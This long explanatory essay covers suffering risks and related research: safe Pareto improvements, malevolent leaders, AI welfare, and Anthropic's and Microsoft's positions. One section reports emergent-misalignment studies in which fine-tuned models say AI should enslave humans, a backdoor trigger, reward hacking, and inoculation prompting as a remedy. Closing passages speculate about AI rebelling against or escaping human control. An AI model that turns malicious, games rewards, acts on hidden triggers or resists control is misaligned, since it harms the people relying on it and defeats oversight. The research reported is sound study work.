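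DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions each agent will prefer to use such a program, and will end up no worse off than if it had conceded everything the other side demanded. The result is strong, but the assumptions are demanding. The agents must make their commitments at the same time, each must be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, and they must not expect anyone who stays out to punish those who take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is now trying to find out which of these assumptions it can relax. It has also found that one of the paper's algorithms needs repair, because the algorithm offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves agents open to exploitation.

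Researchers have not settled how to tell whether an agent has raised its demands because it expects the improvement to protect it. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. This looks fair, but the AI might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. The counterpart could then complain that the improvement had left it worse off, and researchers disagree about whether that complaint should count.

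The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI will probably discover safe Pareto improvements without help because they are so useful, which limits how much good CLR's own work can do. It worries about cases in which people or early AI systems accidentally rule the option out. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test whether current models recommend rash commitments, and to ask AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort. It acknowledges that such efforts could backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have helped.

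### Malevolent people

The agents in these models do harm to get something. In April 2020, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay is about people who may want to do harm for its own sake, or at least don't mind it.

They used "malevolent" for people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits. They argued that dictators with such traits, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, had been involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and that a similar person who controlled advanced AI could do far more damage. They named both existential and suffering risks.

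They recommended research on tests for malevolence that a clever subject can't cheat, which institutions could use to screen candidates for very powerful positions. They also considered selecting against such traits if people ever began to engineer highly intelligent humans, and urged extreme caution about it. The case for such tests is attractive because it doesn't depend on a theory about digital minds or space colonization, and because hardly anybody wants sadistic rulers. In practice, however, a ruler dangerous enough to need screening may also be powerful enough to refuse it, and a government could use an official test of character against its opponents.

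### Malicious models

An AI system could also become malicious without a malicious owner. CLR studies the "personas" of language models, the characters they seem to take on in conversation. In its review of 2025, it said that it considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of failure for s-risks. An indifferent AI might kill people, but a spiteful one would have a reason to keep them alive and make them suffer.

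Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers at CLR, published the best-known evidence in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

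Models didn't become misaligned when the researchers trained them on secure code, or on the same kind of faulty code in conversations where users had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flaws in the code can't fully explain the misalignment, and what the code implied about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. The researchers chose the questions partly because the answers were revealing, so the 20% figure doesn't show how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

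Other experiments produced the same effect with different data. One group trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to get a high score. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used harmless examples in which an assistant expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model trained on these gave some misaligned answers, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The effect evidently doesn't require training on bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues hypothesize that models treat the strange answers as a sign of ill will.

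Six of their paper's seven authors gave CLR as an affiliation. The paper is mainly about a remedy, which is to start every training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They first tried this on a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

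The instruction for the misaligned models was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers in the experiments on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow skill in the data. The likely explanation for the reduction is that training changes a model most when it predicts the data poorly. If the instruction already makes the malicious data easier to predict, training does less to make the model malicious in general.

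The controls support this. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared in a message. They largely disarmed the trigger by mentioning "an unusual token" in the training instruction, without saying what the token was.

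However, the treatment suppresses the malice more than it removes it. When researchers told a treated model "You write insecure code", it could still give broadly misaligned answers, although they had never used that instruction in training and it doesn't ask for anything evil. They call this result mysterious. The method also requires developers to have some idea of what might go wrong, because they have to describe it.

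Larger laboratories took up both lines of research. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions work on emergent misalignment by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic found that inoculation prompting also worked against reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it.

In June 2026, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues asked in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* why the effect is so uneven, with the same model answering one question well and another badly. They found that a model's internal activity when it read a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so some of the unevenness seems to come from the original model. They also varied the pace of training but found no convincing case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment.

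In other work, which is closer to the original fear but still unpublished, CLR has trained models on games in which one player can gain only if the other loses, to see whether the models become spiteful in general.

### What became of the word "suffering"

Only some of this writing makes its link to s-risks clear. Baumann's post on surrogate goals opens by calling threats an important form of agential s-risks. Clifton's agenda, published three years later, refers to catastrophic cooperation failures and to making AI beneficial to "sentient life". Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper uses the example of two imaginary countries in a dispute over oil. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a research programme "with a focus on achieving cooperation". The experiments with language models are about AI safety.

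In some technical papers, the link to earlier work on astronomical suffering appears only in the references. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a paper on safe Pareto improvements, cites Baumann's post and Clifton's agenda.

Because the wording is neutral, a mathematician can check a proof about Aliceland, and an engineer can rerun an experiment on insecure code, without deciding whether computer programs can suffer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has more than 40 authors. They include Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer, but also many researchers with no connection to CLR. So many people would probably not have signed a report on astronomical suffering.

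A critic could object that these researchers no longer work on s-risks at all. CLR states its reasons openly in its annual reviews, so the objection is weak if it alleges secrecy. It is much stronger as a complaint about evidence, because nobody has shown that a failure of bargaining between AI systems would cause astronomical suffering. A war might instead destroy resources or kill everyone quickly. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof is the same whether the −3 for war in their table stands for burning oil wells or billions of tortured minds.

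Threats provide the more direct link, because a threatener looks for whatever its target most wants to avoid, and for a compassionate target that could well be suffering. For a threat to cause suffering on a vast scale, the AI systems would need enough power, the target would have to refuse, and the threatener would have to carry out the threat. The research would help only if a surrogate goal were also in place and believable. The papers make that last condition a little more plausible but don't estimate how likely the others are.

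The malicious models in these experiments said that humans deserve enslavement, but they were far from able to enslave anyone, and they behaved well most of the time. Still, the results weaken the objection that evil intent is improbable, which Daniel accepted in his 2017 talk. It now appears that developers can accidentally produce a model that at least talks like an evil character, using data that contain nothing evil. No one yet knows whether such a character would persist in a powerful AI that acts on its own.

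Donors who want above all to prevent astronomical suffering have reason to value this research only if it reduces s-risks, though people who care about AI safety for other reasons can value it even if it doesn't. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was still developing ways to judge whether its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements would reduce s-risks or make them worse.

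## Books and introductions for a wider audience

Anyone who writes an introduction to s-risks has to use the word "suffering" and decide how much horror to describe, while researchers who study bargaining between AI systems can leave the word out of their papers. Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann, the founders of CRS, each wrote a book. Vinding's is a long defence of suffering-focused ethics with one chapter on s-risks, and Baumann's is a short guide to s-risks.

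### Vinding's argument

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks the reader to imagine being offered $100 on the condition that somebody is tortured for an hour. Few people would think it defensible to accept. If you could instead prevent an hour of torture by giving away $100, the possible outcomes would be practically the same, yet keeping the money seems much less wrong than taking it. Vinding attributes this difference to omission bias, our tendency to judge harm we cause more harshly than harm we allow.

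A classical utilitarian could agree with all of that. Vinding's more distinctive claim is that our highest priority should be preventing moments when people suffer so badly that they cannot consent to it however hard they try, and feel that nothing good could ever make up for it. One of his examples is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated Cowart for 14 months against his will. He later earned a law degree, married and described his life as happy, but still wished he had died instead.

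Someone else might feel a joy so great that they thought it worth any amount of suffering. Vinding doubts that such joy exists, but if it does, the two judgements conflict and we need a way to choose between them. He sides with whoever is worst off. Suppose two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride, the other would hate it, and neither would mind missing it. Most people would keep them both off.

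Vinding thinks common sense arguably gives the same answer however many children would enjoy the ride. That is harder to accept, since few schools would cancel a compulsory trip because one child would hate it if a hundred others would love it. Vinding can reply that a bad day out is nothing like torture, but then the example does little to show that extreme suffering outweighs everything else.

In the chapter on s-risks, Vinding applies the argument to space. He imagines a future with 10³² people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy and the remaining 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering. He asks whether even that much happiness could justify creating so many victims, and calls this the astronomical atrocity problem.

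Readers can find the problem troubling without accepting his view of extreme suffering. Some people think extra happiness matters slightly less the more of it there already is, while each additional victim matters just as much as the last. For them, a trade-off acceptable on Earth could become unacceptable across a galaxy.

Vinding argues that an s-risk requires only two things: large-scale space colonization and too little concern for suffering. He cites plans to settle Mars as evidence that the first is possible and factory farming as evidence of the second. He also draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, who expect distant settlements to live in constant fear of one another and often go to war. If they are right, expansion could make both extinction and astronomical suffering more likely, so even people who care mainly about survival would have reason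 to oppose it.

He doesn't recommend a campaign against space travel, because if compassionate people stayed on Earth, less compassionate ones might settle space instead. Like Tomasik, he prefers cooperation. He also wants more research and more people who care about suffering.

### How Vinding handles horror

Vinding believes that people underestimate extreme suffering because they avoid thinking about it, as he did when he was a classical utilitarian. He therefore spends several pages describing real cases, including torture, murder and animals eaten alive. He warns readers that the examples may be traumatizing, and puts links to video footage in footnotes. He then says he will spare readers further examples, and gives a source for those who want more.

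Most of these cases have already happened, so describing them gives nobody a new idea. But Vinding also quotes Knutsson on how a notorious method of execution could be made even worse, to show that physical injury is only part of what makes torture terrible. This is closer to the kind of detail that people worried an extorter might use. The chapter on s-risks is much drier and has no scenes of what the victims would go through.

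### Readers' reactions to Vinding

Vinding's forum announcement, *New book — "Suffering-Focused Ethics"* (2020), includes a blurb in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wrote that Vinding "breaks the taboo". Metzinger added that nobody wants to discuss the problem of suffering and that doing so is bad for an academic career. His remark about careers is a professor's testimony, though it comes from a blurb meant to sell the book and concerns suffering in general.

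One reader of the first half complained of being persuaded instead of informed, saying that Vinding listed many biases against focusing on suffering, made almost no comparison with biases in its favour, and conceded very little to his opponents. Vinding replied that most of these biases lead people to give suffering less attention than their own ethical views require, whatever those views are, and that one section does cover biases in the other direction. He said he had found no persuasive argument that creating pleasure can justify extreme suffering, so conceding one would have been dishonest, and he asked the reader to supply one.

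The reader withdrew a further charge, that Vinding retreated to weaker positions when challenged, but still felt that he had listed opposing views without really exploring them. The book nevertheless led the reader to think that extreme suffering is very hard, though not impossible, to outweigh, and that people who want to reduce suffering can cooperate with people who want more happy lives.

The book probably had a small audience. At one point, Goodreads, a website where people record what they read, listed 90 people as reading it and 335 as wanting to read it.

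### Baumann's short guide

Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is about 100 pages long, compared with 450 for Vinding's book. Baumann wrote in the announcement, *New book on s-risks*, that there was no single comprehensive introduction to s-risks and that effective altruists somewhat neglected the subject. Baumann wrote the book mainly for longtermists in that movement, hoping to increase their interest and prompt further work.

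CRS gave the book away as a PDF and later offered a limited number of free printed copies. A professionally narrated audiobook followed in January 2023. According to *New s-risks audiobook available now*, it lasts 2 hours and 40 minutes and is free on YouTube.

Baumann's definition is close to Sotala and Gloor's, and requires "severe suffering on an astronomical scale". Baumann divides s-risks into agential, incidental and natural ones, the division that DiGiovanni borrowed. Baumann also separates the s-risks we can imagine from those we can't, just as nobody in ancient Greece could have foreseen nuclear war, and distinguishes s-risks by whether the victims would be humans, other animals or artificial beings. Baumann sets aside any suffering we can't influence, such as suffering in parts of the universe that nobody from Earth can reach.

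The philosopher Mat Rozas of the University of Santiago de Compostela gives the fullest published account of Baumann's argument in *Review of the book* (2023). Rozas explains that Baumann thinks artificial sentient beings could become very cheap and profitable to create. For instance, scientists might find that experiments on vast numbers of artificial minds gave the most reliable results.

Baumann's case for giving s-risks priority starts from the idea that it doesn't matter morally when someone lives. Far more individuals will probably live in the future than are alive now, so their suffering deserves great weight. Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at one in a thousand or more. At one in a thousand, a disaster a million times worse than some certain harm would still involve a thousand times as much expected suffering. Baumann warns that the matter may not be so simple, because the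 effects of our actions are hard to predict and other people may undo them. But hardly anyone has worked on the problem, so Baumann expects early efforts to be especially valuable.

### Risk factors and remedies

Five of the book's eleven chapters are about what to do. Baumann starts with risk factors, which make astronomical suffering more likely or more severe. They include powerful technology, large-scale space colonization, conflict, malevolent leaders and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. People can work on these without predicting exactly which disaster will happen. A later forum essay, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends this indirect approach partly because several risk factors together may be especially dangerous.

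Baumann gives particular attention to moral advocacy, arguing that future people's values will strongly influence how they treat others. If they care about every sentient being, they are less likely to build an economy that depends on the misery of some. Baumann cautions that such advocacy could provoke conflict or spread the wrong values. Rozas finds these harms much less plausible than the benefits.

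Baumann suggests that better politics could also help, for example by gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, which might reduce conflict and instability. Baumann thinks halting technological progress is unrealistic, so wants AI safety to keep pace with it and governments to avoid arms races. Readers can also help build a movement that is able to act when people know more.

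Much of this advice would be worth following even if s-risks were impossible. That makes it easier to accept but weakens the claim that the problem is neglected. DiGiovanni makes this point about political polarization, which many people already try to reduce for other reasons.

### Rozas's objections

Rozas agreed with most of the book and called it groundbreaking, but had three objections. The first was that the threshold for an s-risk is too high. By Baumann's definition, the rise of factory farming was not an s-risk, because the suffering was not astronomical. Rozas would count any possible future with "substantial amounts of suffering". But this would also include many ordinary wars and famines, which already have names and organizations devoted to them.

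The second objection concerns adding up everyone's suffering. If a vast number of people lived wonderful lives, except that each had a slightly unpleasant sensation for a few minutes, their total discomfort could be astronomical, but this future would hardly be a catastrophe. The objection works against the definition in Rozas's review, which mentions only the total amount of suffering, but not against the wording Knutsson quotes from the book, which requires the suffering to be severe.

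Rozas suggests looking at average well-being instead, but admits that this also has unpalatable implications. Vinding's example shows how serious they are. If one person in a hundred million lives in torment and everyone else is extremely happy, the average barely changes, yet 10²⁴ people are in torment.

Finally, Rozas says Baumann overlooks the problem of fanaticism. If we simply multiply probability by badness, a bad enough outcome should dominate our decisions however improbable it is. Most people find this very hard to accept. Baumann could reply, as Daniel did to the comparison with Pascal's wager, that the disaster's probability isn't tiny. But the chance that one donor or researcher will prevent it must be far smaller, so this reply only partly answers the objection. Rozas thinks people worried about fanaticism could work on less severe but more probable kinds of suffering.

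### Comparison with the 2019 advice

In its guidelines, EAF had asked writers to stress practical steps, use graphic descriptions only where necessary and present good arguments against their own views. *Avoiding the Worst* fits this advice well. Baumann spends nearly half of the chapters on remedies, and argues that people who don't hold suffering-focused views also have reason to care about s-risks. The publicity mentions *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror* but describes no torture. Readers who commented on the announcement were less restrained, and recommended a novel about digital hells and a comic that one of them had found "psychologically scarring".

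Vinding's book fits less well because he says that, for anyone who gives suffering priority, space colonization is probably very bad in expectation. EAF preferred its writers to leave out pessimistic conclusions of this sort. He does, however, reject violence, urge cooperation and devote a chapter to objections. He kept making such pessimistic arguments, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on suffering-focused ethics* (2023) includes one that uses historical examples to argue against optimism about the future.

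EAF had partly funded Vinding's work on the book, and Knutsson had understood that the guidelines bound everyone it funded. Either EAF applied them loosely or they didn't cover this grant, which Vinding may have received before the guidelines existed. Vinding disclosed the funding and said that parts of the book explained his disagreements with EAF.

In the comments on his announcement, he also challenged the reasoning behind the guidelines. He argued that effective altruists with suffering-focused views are unusually cooperative and can steer others with similar values away from naive or dangerous plans, so marginalizing them would make the world less safe. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the people most likely to do harm would listen to them.

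Neither author said the guidelines had influenced their writing. Baumann's restraint could equally come from wanting to persuade longtermists, many of whom are optimistic.

### Introductions for people choosing what to work on

The careers charity 80,000 Hours endorsed Beckstead's request for more attention to s-risks and now has a page about them. It thinks that the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen, because there may be so many more individuals. But it guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. It also says that this is hard to know because so few people have studied s-risks.

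The charity estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing these risks. It rates the problem "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top priorities. The EA Forum's *S-risk* entry records that in 2022 the rating was "potential highest priority area". The change may reflect new labels as much as a lower opinion of the problem.

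In a beginner's guide that CLR published in 2023, DiGiovanni agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The case for working on these s-risks then depends partly on whether anyone can prevent them.

DiGiovanni discusses that question at length. Any action we take now will have countless effects over millions of years, and we can't foresee most of them. DiGiovanni proposes looking for states of the world that would last a very long time once they began. For example, an AI might defeat all its rivals and prevent anyone from changing its goals. If people can make such a dangerous state less likely in the next few decades, they don't have to predict everything that happens afterwards.

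DiGiovanni admits that they would still have to know which lasting states are dangerous. The other option is to put future people, who will know more, in a better position to prevent s-risks. Neither answer satisfied everyone at CLR. Clifton resigned as its director two years later over the same uncertainty.

### An argument from the ethics of risk

Knutsson wrote his 2025 article for academic readers. He started from ordinary judgements about when it is acceptable to endanger other people, and didn't ask readers to accept a general theory such as utilitarianism. For example, driving a badly injured stranger to hospital slightly too fast, to save them from chronic pain, seems justified even though it puts pedestrians at a little more risk. It would not be justified if you did it only to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

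Knutsson calls something a pure benefit if it doesn't reduce anything bad. A possible example is the happiness of a person who would not otherwise have existed. He concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction, or ensure that the future contains good things, only in ways that don't also increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The argument is strongest against creating new happy people when doing so harms others. It is weaker against preventing a deadly pandemic, because that would also protect people alive today from serious harm.

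He is also less guarded than EAF wanted its writers to be. To explain what an extreme s-risk is, he asks readers to imagine a world as terrible as possible, full of relentless torment, whose innocent victims beg to be killed. The description takes only a few sentences, and he immediately adds that a world with somewhat fewer victims, or less severe suffering, would still count if the victims were in an awful state. He suggests that some philosophical ideas, such as a belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe, might be risk factors, but says this doesn't mean anyone should silence them.

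### The animated video

In 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released a video on s-risks for a general audience. Allen Liu, who had won a script contest, was its main writer. One danger it describes, also raised in Daniel's talk, is a sentient program that can't tell anyone it is suffering. In the video, the program is copied onto billions of computers.

The writers answered the complaint that s-risks sound like science fiction by pointing out that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1914. They also compared precautions against s-risks to seat belts, which people wear although their chance of dying in a car crash in the next year is only about one in 10,000. The comparison explains why small risks can matter, but researchers have no record for s-risks like the one they have for car crashes.

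The video asked viewers to imagine many happy galaxies and one full of people in extreme suffering, and suggested that freeing that one galaxy would be a tremendous good. It didn't tell viewers to expect a bad future.

Despite the introduction's caution, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether it followed that human extinction could be desirable as a way to avoid an s-risk. EAF had worried that readers would draw this conclusion. Because the question was public, other people could answer it. One person replied that it did follow if an s-risk was likely enough. Others said that many things that make extinction more likely also make s-risks more likely, and that it would be far better to work directly on preventing s-risks.

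Readers also disagreed about what counted as an s-risk. One proposed treating factory farming as an s-risk that had already happened, which would make the idea seem less like science fiction. Another strongly objected that factory farming was bad but almost nothing compared with digital minds trapped in hell.

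## The overlap with concern for digital minds

Many s-risk scenarios depend on the assumption that computer programs could suffer, as do people who say that factory farming is almost nothing compared with digital minds trapped in hell. In the 2020s more philosophers, and then some AI companies, took up the question of whether programs could suffer under the name "AI welfare", meaning the interests AI systems would have if anything could benefit or harm them. Most of them were thinking of chatbots and their near successors, not civilizations spread across galaxies.

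### From one suffering program to an s-risk

The argument that connects the two subjects is that normal commercial use of programs could cause an incidental s-risk without anyone intending harm. This could happen if some programs can suffer, people can copy them cheaply, ordinary work makes them suffer, and nobody protects them. Demand for cheap meat led to factory farming in much the same way.

The main reason to doubt that programs can suffer is that feeling may depend on living cells. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) note in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that experts still disagree about whether digital chips playing the same role as cells would be enough. If chips wouldn't be enough, the argument fails however many programs there are.

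The safest assumption is that digital minds would be cheap to copy, since copying software already costs almost nothing. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes much less, so a company that has trained one can run many copies at once. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, two identical bad experiences may not be twice as bad as one. But copies that do different work would soon stop being identical.

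It is less clear that digital minds would suffer from their work. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain nearly as much from any single meal. Engineers wouldn't have to reproduce this imbalance, and could design minds that were happy almost all the time. But Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, sees a commercial incentive to build systems that suffer. If suffering made AI systems learn faster, as it does animals, companies that used it could drive those that didn't out of business.

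The treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent for protecting digital minds. Long and colleagues observe that people have been slow to accept the evidence that animals can feel, partly because whole industries depend on ignoring it. A conscious image generator or trading program might get even less sympathy than a pig, because it has no face or voice. But chatbots can plead for themselves, and in one survey that Long and colleagues cite, most Americans already thought there was some chance that language models were conscious. People might therefore protect some digital minds much sooner than they protected animals.

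Someone who gave each of the four assumptions a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of all four at about 6%. A 6% chance of astronomical suffering would still be far too high to ignore, but it would take a separate argument to show that the suffering would be on that scale.

### How copying and speed multiply the total

If a company ran a million copies of a program that can suffer, each thinking 1,000 times as fast as a human, the copies would live through a billion years of experience in one calendar year. If they suffered 1% of the time, 10 million of those years would be suffering. With 100 million copies, the total would be 100 billion years, including a billion years of suffering. That total is more than 12 times as much as all eight billion living humans experience in the same year.

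Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than we do, because computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire. At a million times human speed, an 80-year life would take about 42 minutes. In a research agenda on digital minds, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin likewise imagine a mind living many lifetimes in a few hours.

However, Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first take nearly twice as much hardware. The hardware for one copy at 1,000 times human speed could therefore run about 1,000 copies at normal speed, with the same total amount of experience. That total depends on the available computing power. Speed matters more to the individual victim, who could suffer for centuries before anyone noticed, like the virtual assistant in the story Daniel told in 2017.

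Even a billion years of suffering in a single calendar year might not meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk. Long and colleagues estimate that quintillions of animals are alive at any time. If a small fraction of them can suffer, Earth's history already contains far more suffering than this company could cause. To exceed that amount, digital minds would need vastly more computing power, a very long time, or a capacity for much worse suffering than animals have.

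Davis, who runs the research organization Rethink Priorities, says its work on digital minds includes the first systematic estimate of how many there could be by 2050. The estimate was hundreds of millions, uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If that many digital minds suffered, it would be a serious moral problem, but they would be far fewer than the 70 billion land animals killed for meat each year.

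### Metzinger's proposed ban

Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious experience in machines ("synthetic phenomenology") or knowingly risks doing so.

He argues that evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering, by filling the Earth with animals that can feel pain, and that AI could cause a second, which might be larger and more intense. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of what suffering would be in something without a brain. But the harm could be enormous and irreversible, and he thinks we should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. He therefore wants research on consciousness and suffering to come first, and governments could lift the ban early or extend it depending on what researchers learn.

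A second explosion worse than the first would be an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition. Metzinger is thinking of machines on Earth that might one day far outnumber humans, so his argument doesn't depend on space colonization. He also prioritizes reducing suffering over increasing happiness, and refers readers to Vinding's book for the reasons.

To start the research, he proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

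- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It can have experiences that it wants to end.
- It can't recognize those experiences as mere representations produced inside it, just as someone looking through a very clean window doesn't see the glass.

Metzinger claims that each condition is necessary, so engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of them. For example, a robot that always experienced its pain signals as signals might avoid damage without suffering from it. The idea is attractive but relies on Metzinger's own theory of the self, and the extra processing might make the robot less efficient.

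*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case, as he formulated it, rests on a category error. The ban would also be hard to apply, because without a theory of consciousness, researchers can't tell which projects risk creating it. Regulators who interpreted "knowingly risks" strictly would have to stop much of AI research, while a loose interpretation would stop only the few laboratories that openly try to build conscious machines. Metzinger admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

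### Allowing only minds we can understand

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley are even more explicit about scale, arguing that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the suffering of living creatures in Earth's history, because digital minds could be very numerous, run very fast, or suffer worse than any animal can. In the extreme case, the suffering of one short-lived program might be so intense that it mattered more than everything else.

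They would let people build advanced digital systems only if we can know what those systems experience. To explain how we could know, they borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose that while you look at a red apple, scientists replace your neurons a few at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If the apple looks green to you by the end, your experience must have changed at some point. The scientists could then switch back and forth across that point, making the apple flicker between red and green. But since the chips do the same job as the neurons, you would keep saying that nothing unusual was happening.

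Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice such a change. They conclude that the digital brain has the same experiences as the original. Its builders could then look for the brain states that accompany suffering in humans and keep the system out of those states.

But this works only for systems that someone could in principle create by gradually replacing the parts of a human brain. A detailed digital copy of a brain would pass the test. Language models probably wouldn't, because they don't have the same functional organization as a brain. The rule would be hardest to enforce on them, the kind of AI that companies are now building. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that such a restrictive rule is less likely to be adopted, and suggest ways to loosen it.

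### A report about the next decade

Long and colleagues see a realistic possibility that AI systems that might exist by about 2035 will matter morally for their own sake. They are much less concerned with astronomical scale.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* describes two ways an AI could come to matter morally. It might be conscious, for instance because it has a "global workspace", a central store through which the different parts of a mind share information. Or it might be a robust agent, able to plan, reason and pursue goals of its own, which could be enough for it to matter even if it felt nothing. People might then wrong an AI without making it suffer, so this part of AI welfare is separate from s-risks.

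The report warns that people may harm conscious systems in huge numbers by wrongly treating them as objects. People may also mistake objects for conscious beings, and so waste resources that humans and animals need, or give political power to machines that use it against us. Long and colleagues therefore recommend only modest first steps. Companies should acknowledge that the issue is important and difficult, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

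They say that the problem could grow by orders of magnitude almost instantly, and cite Tomasik's 2011 essay on astronomical suffering, along with Gloor and Metzinger, in a footnote to that claim. But a company could follow all three recommendations without having any view about the distant future.

### What Anthropic did

For most of the preceding decade, according to Long and colleagues, AI companies seemed to treat AI welfare as an imaginary problem, or one for the far future. By 2024 this was changing. Google advertised for a scientist to study machine consciousness, among other topics, and Kyle Fish, one of Long's co-authors, joined Anthropic.

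In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations, as part of what it called exploratory work on model welfare. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, explains that the models were to do this only as a last resort, after repeatedly refusing and trying to change the subject. They were not to end a conversation if the user seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never see this, but has not published figures on how often it happens.

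On 8 October 2026 Anthropic went further and announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban applies only to extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. People may still swear at Claude in frustration, write dark fiction with it, or test it for research.

The probabilities behind these policies are rough guesses. Goa reports that Fish estimated a 15% chance of consciousness in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, gave an estimate of 15–20% for itself. The model's answer is weak evidence, because developers train language models on human writing about consciousness and can influence the models' answers about themselves.

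The ban does little about the danger that worries people who study s-risks. It restrains users who are cruel on purpose, whereas an incidental s-risk would come from ordinary use. Suppose 100 of a million conversations with a model are cruel. If routine work were even slightly unpleasant for the model, the other 999,900 could easily matter more. The ban might still help indirectly, by making it normal for a company to restrict how people treat its software in case it can suffer.

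### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous mistake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he says that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and calls them "internally hollow" systems that complete sequences and follow instructions.

He also argues that humans will find it hard to control an AI more capable than all of them together, and that doing so may be impossible if the AI believes that it may be conscious and have rights. He accuses Anthropic of teaching Claude to believe this. In its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being that matters morally for its own sake.

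Suleyman told Reuters that he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely (Dastin, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*, 2026). But by December he had said that Microsoft would not adopt similar welfare measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his job (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, 2026).

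Suleyman's claim that AIs don't suffer may well be true of present systems, but he is more certain than the evidence allows. Long and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who believes that conscious AI is far away and perhaps impossible, but still thinks it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The s-risk argument is also mostly about future systems. Suleyman writes that AIs must remain as they are, which suggests he thinks they could change in at least some ways. He and Metzinger might agree that nobody should build a conscious machine, although Metzinger's main reason is to protect the machine.

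The argument about control is harder to dismiss, and some philosophers who take AI welfare seriously accept part of it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. But if such systems did matter morally, this conflict would exist whether or not anyone told them about it, and denying that they matter would not resolve it.

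Other writers think good treatment would make AI safer. Long and colleagues cite work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, and by Sebo, which argues that legal rights for AI would help safety. Metzinger imagines how neglect could be dangerous. A machine that suffers might learn to recognize suffering in others, develop moral principles, and conclude that it owes nothing to people who treat it as a commodity. Both this scenario and Suleyman's, in which an AI rebels because its makers told it that it might have rights, are speculative.

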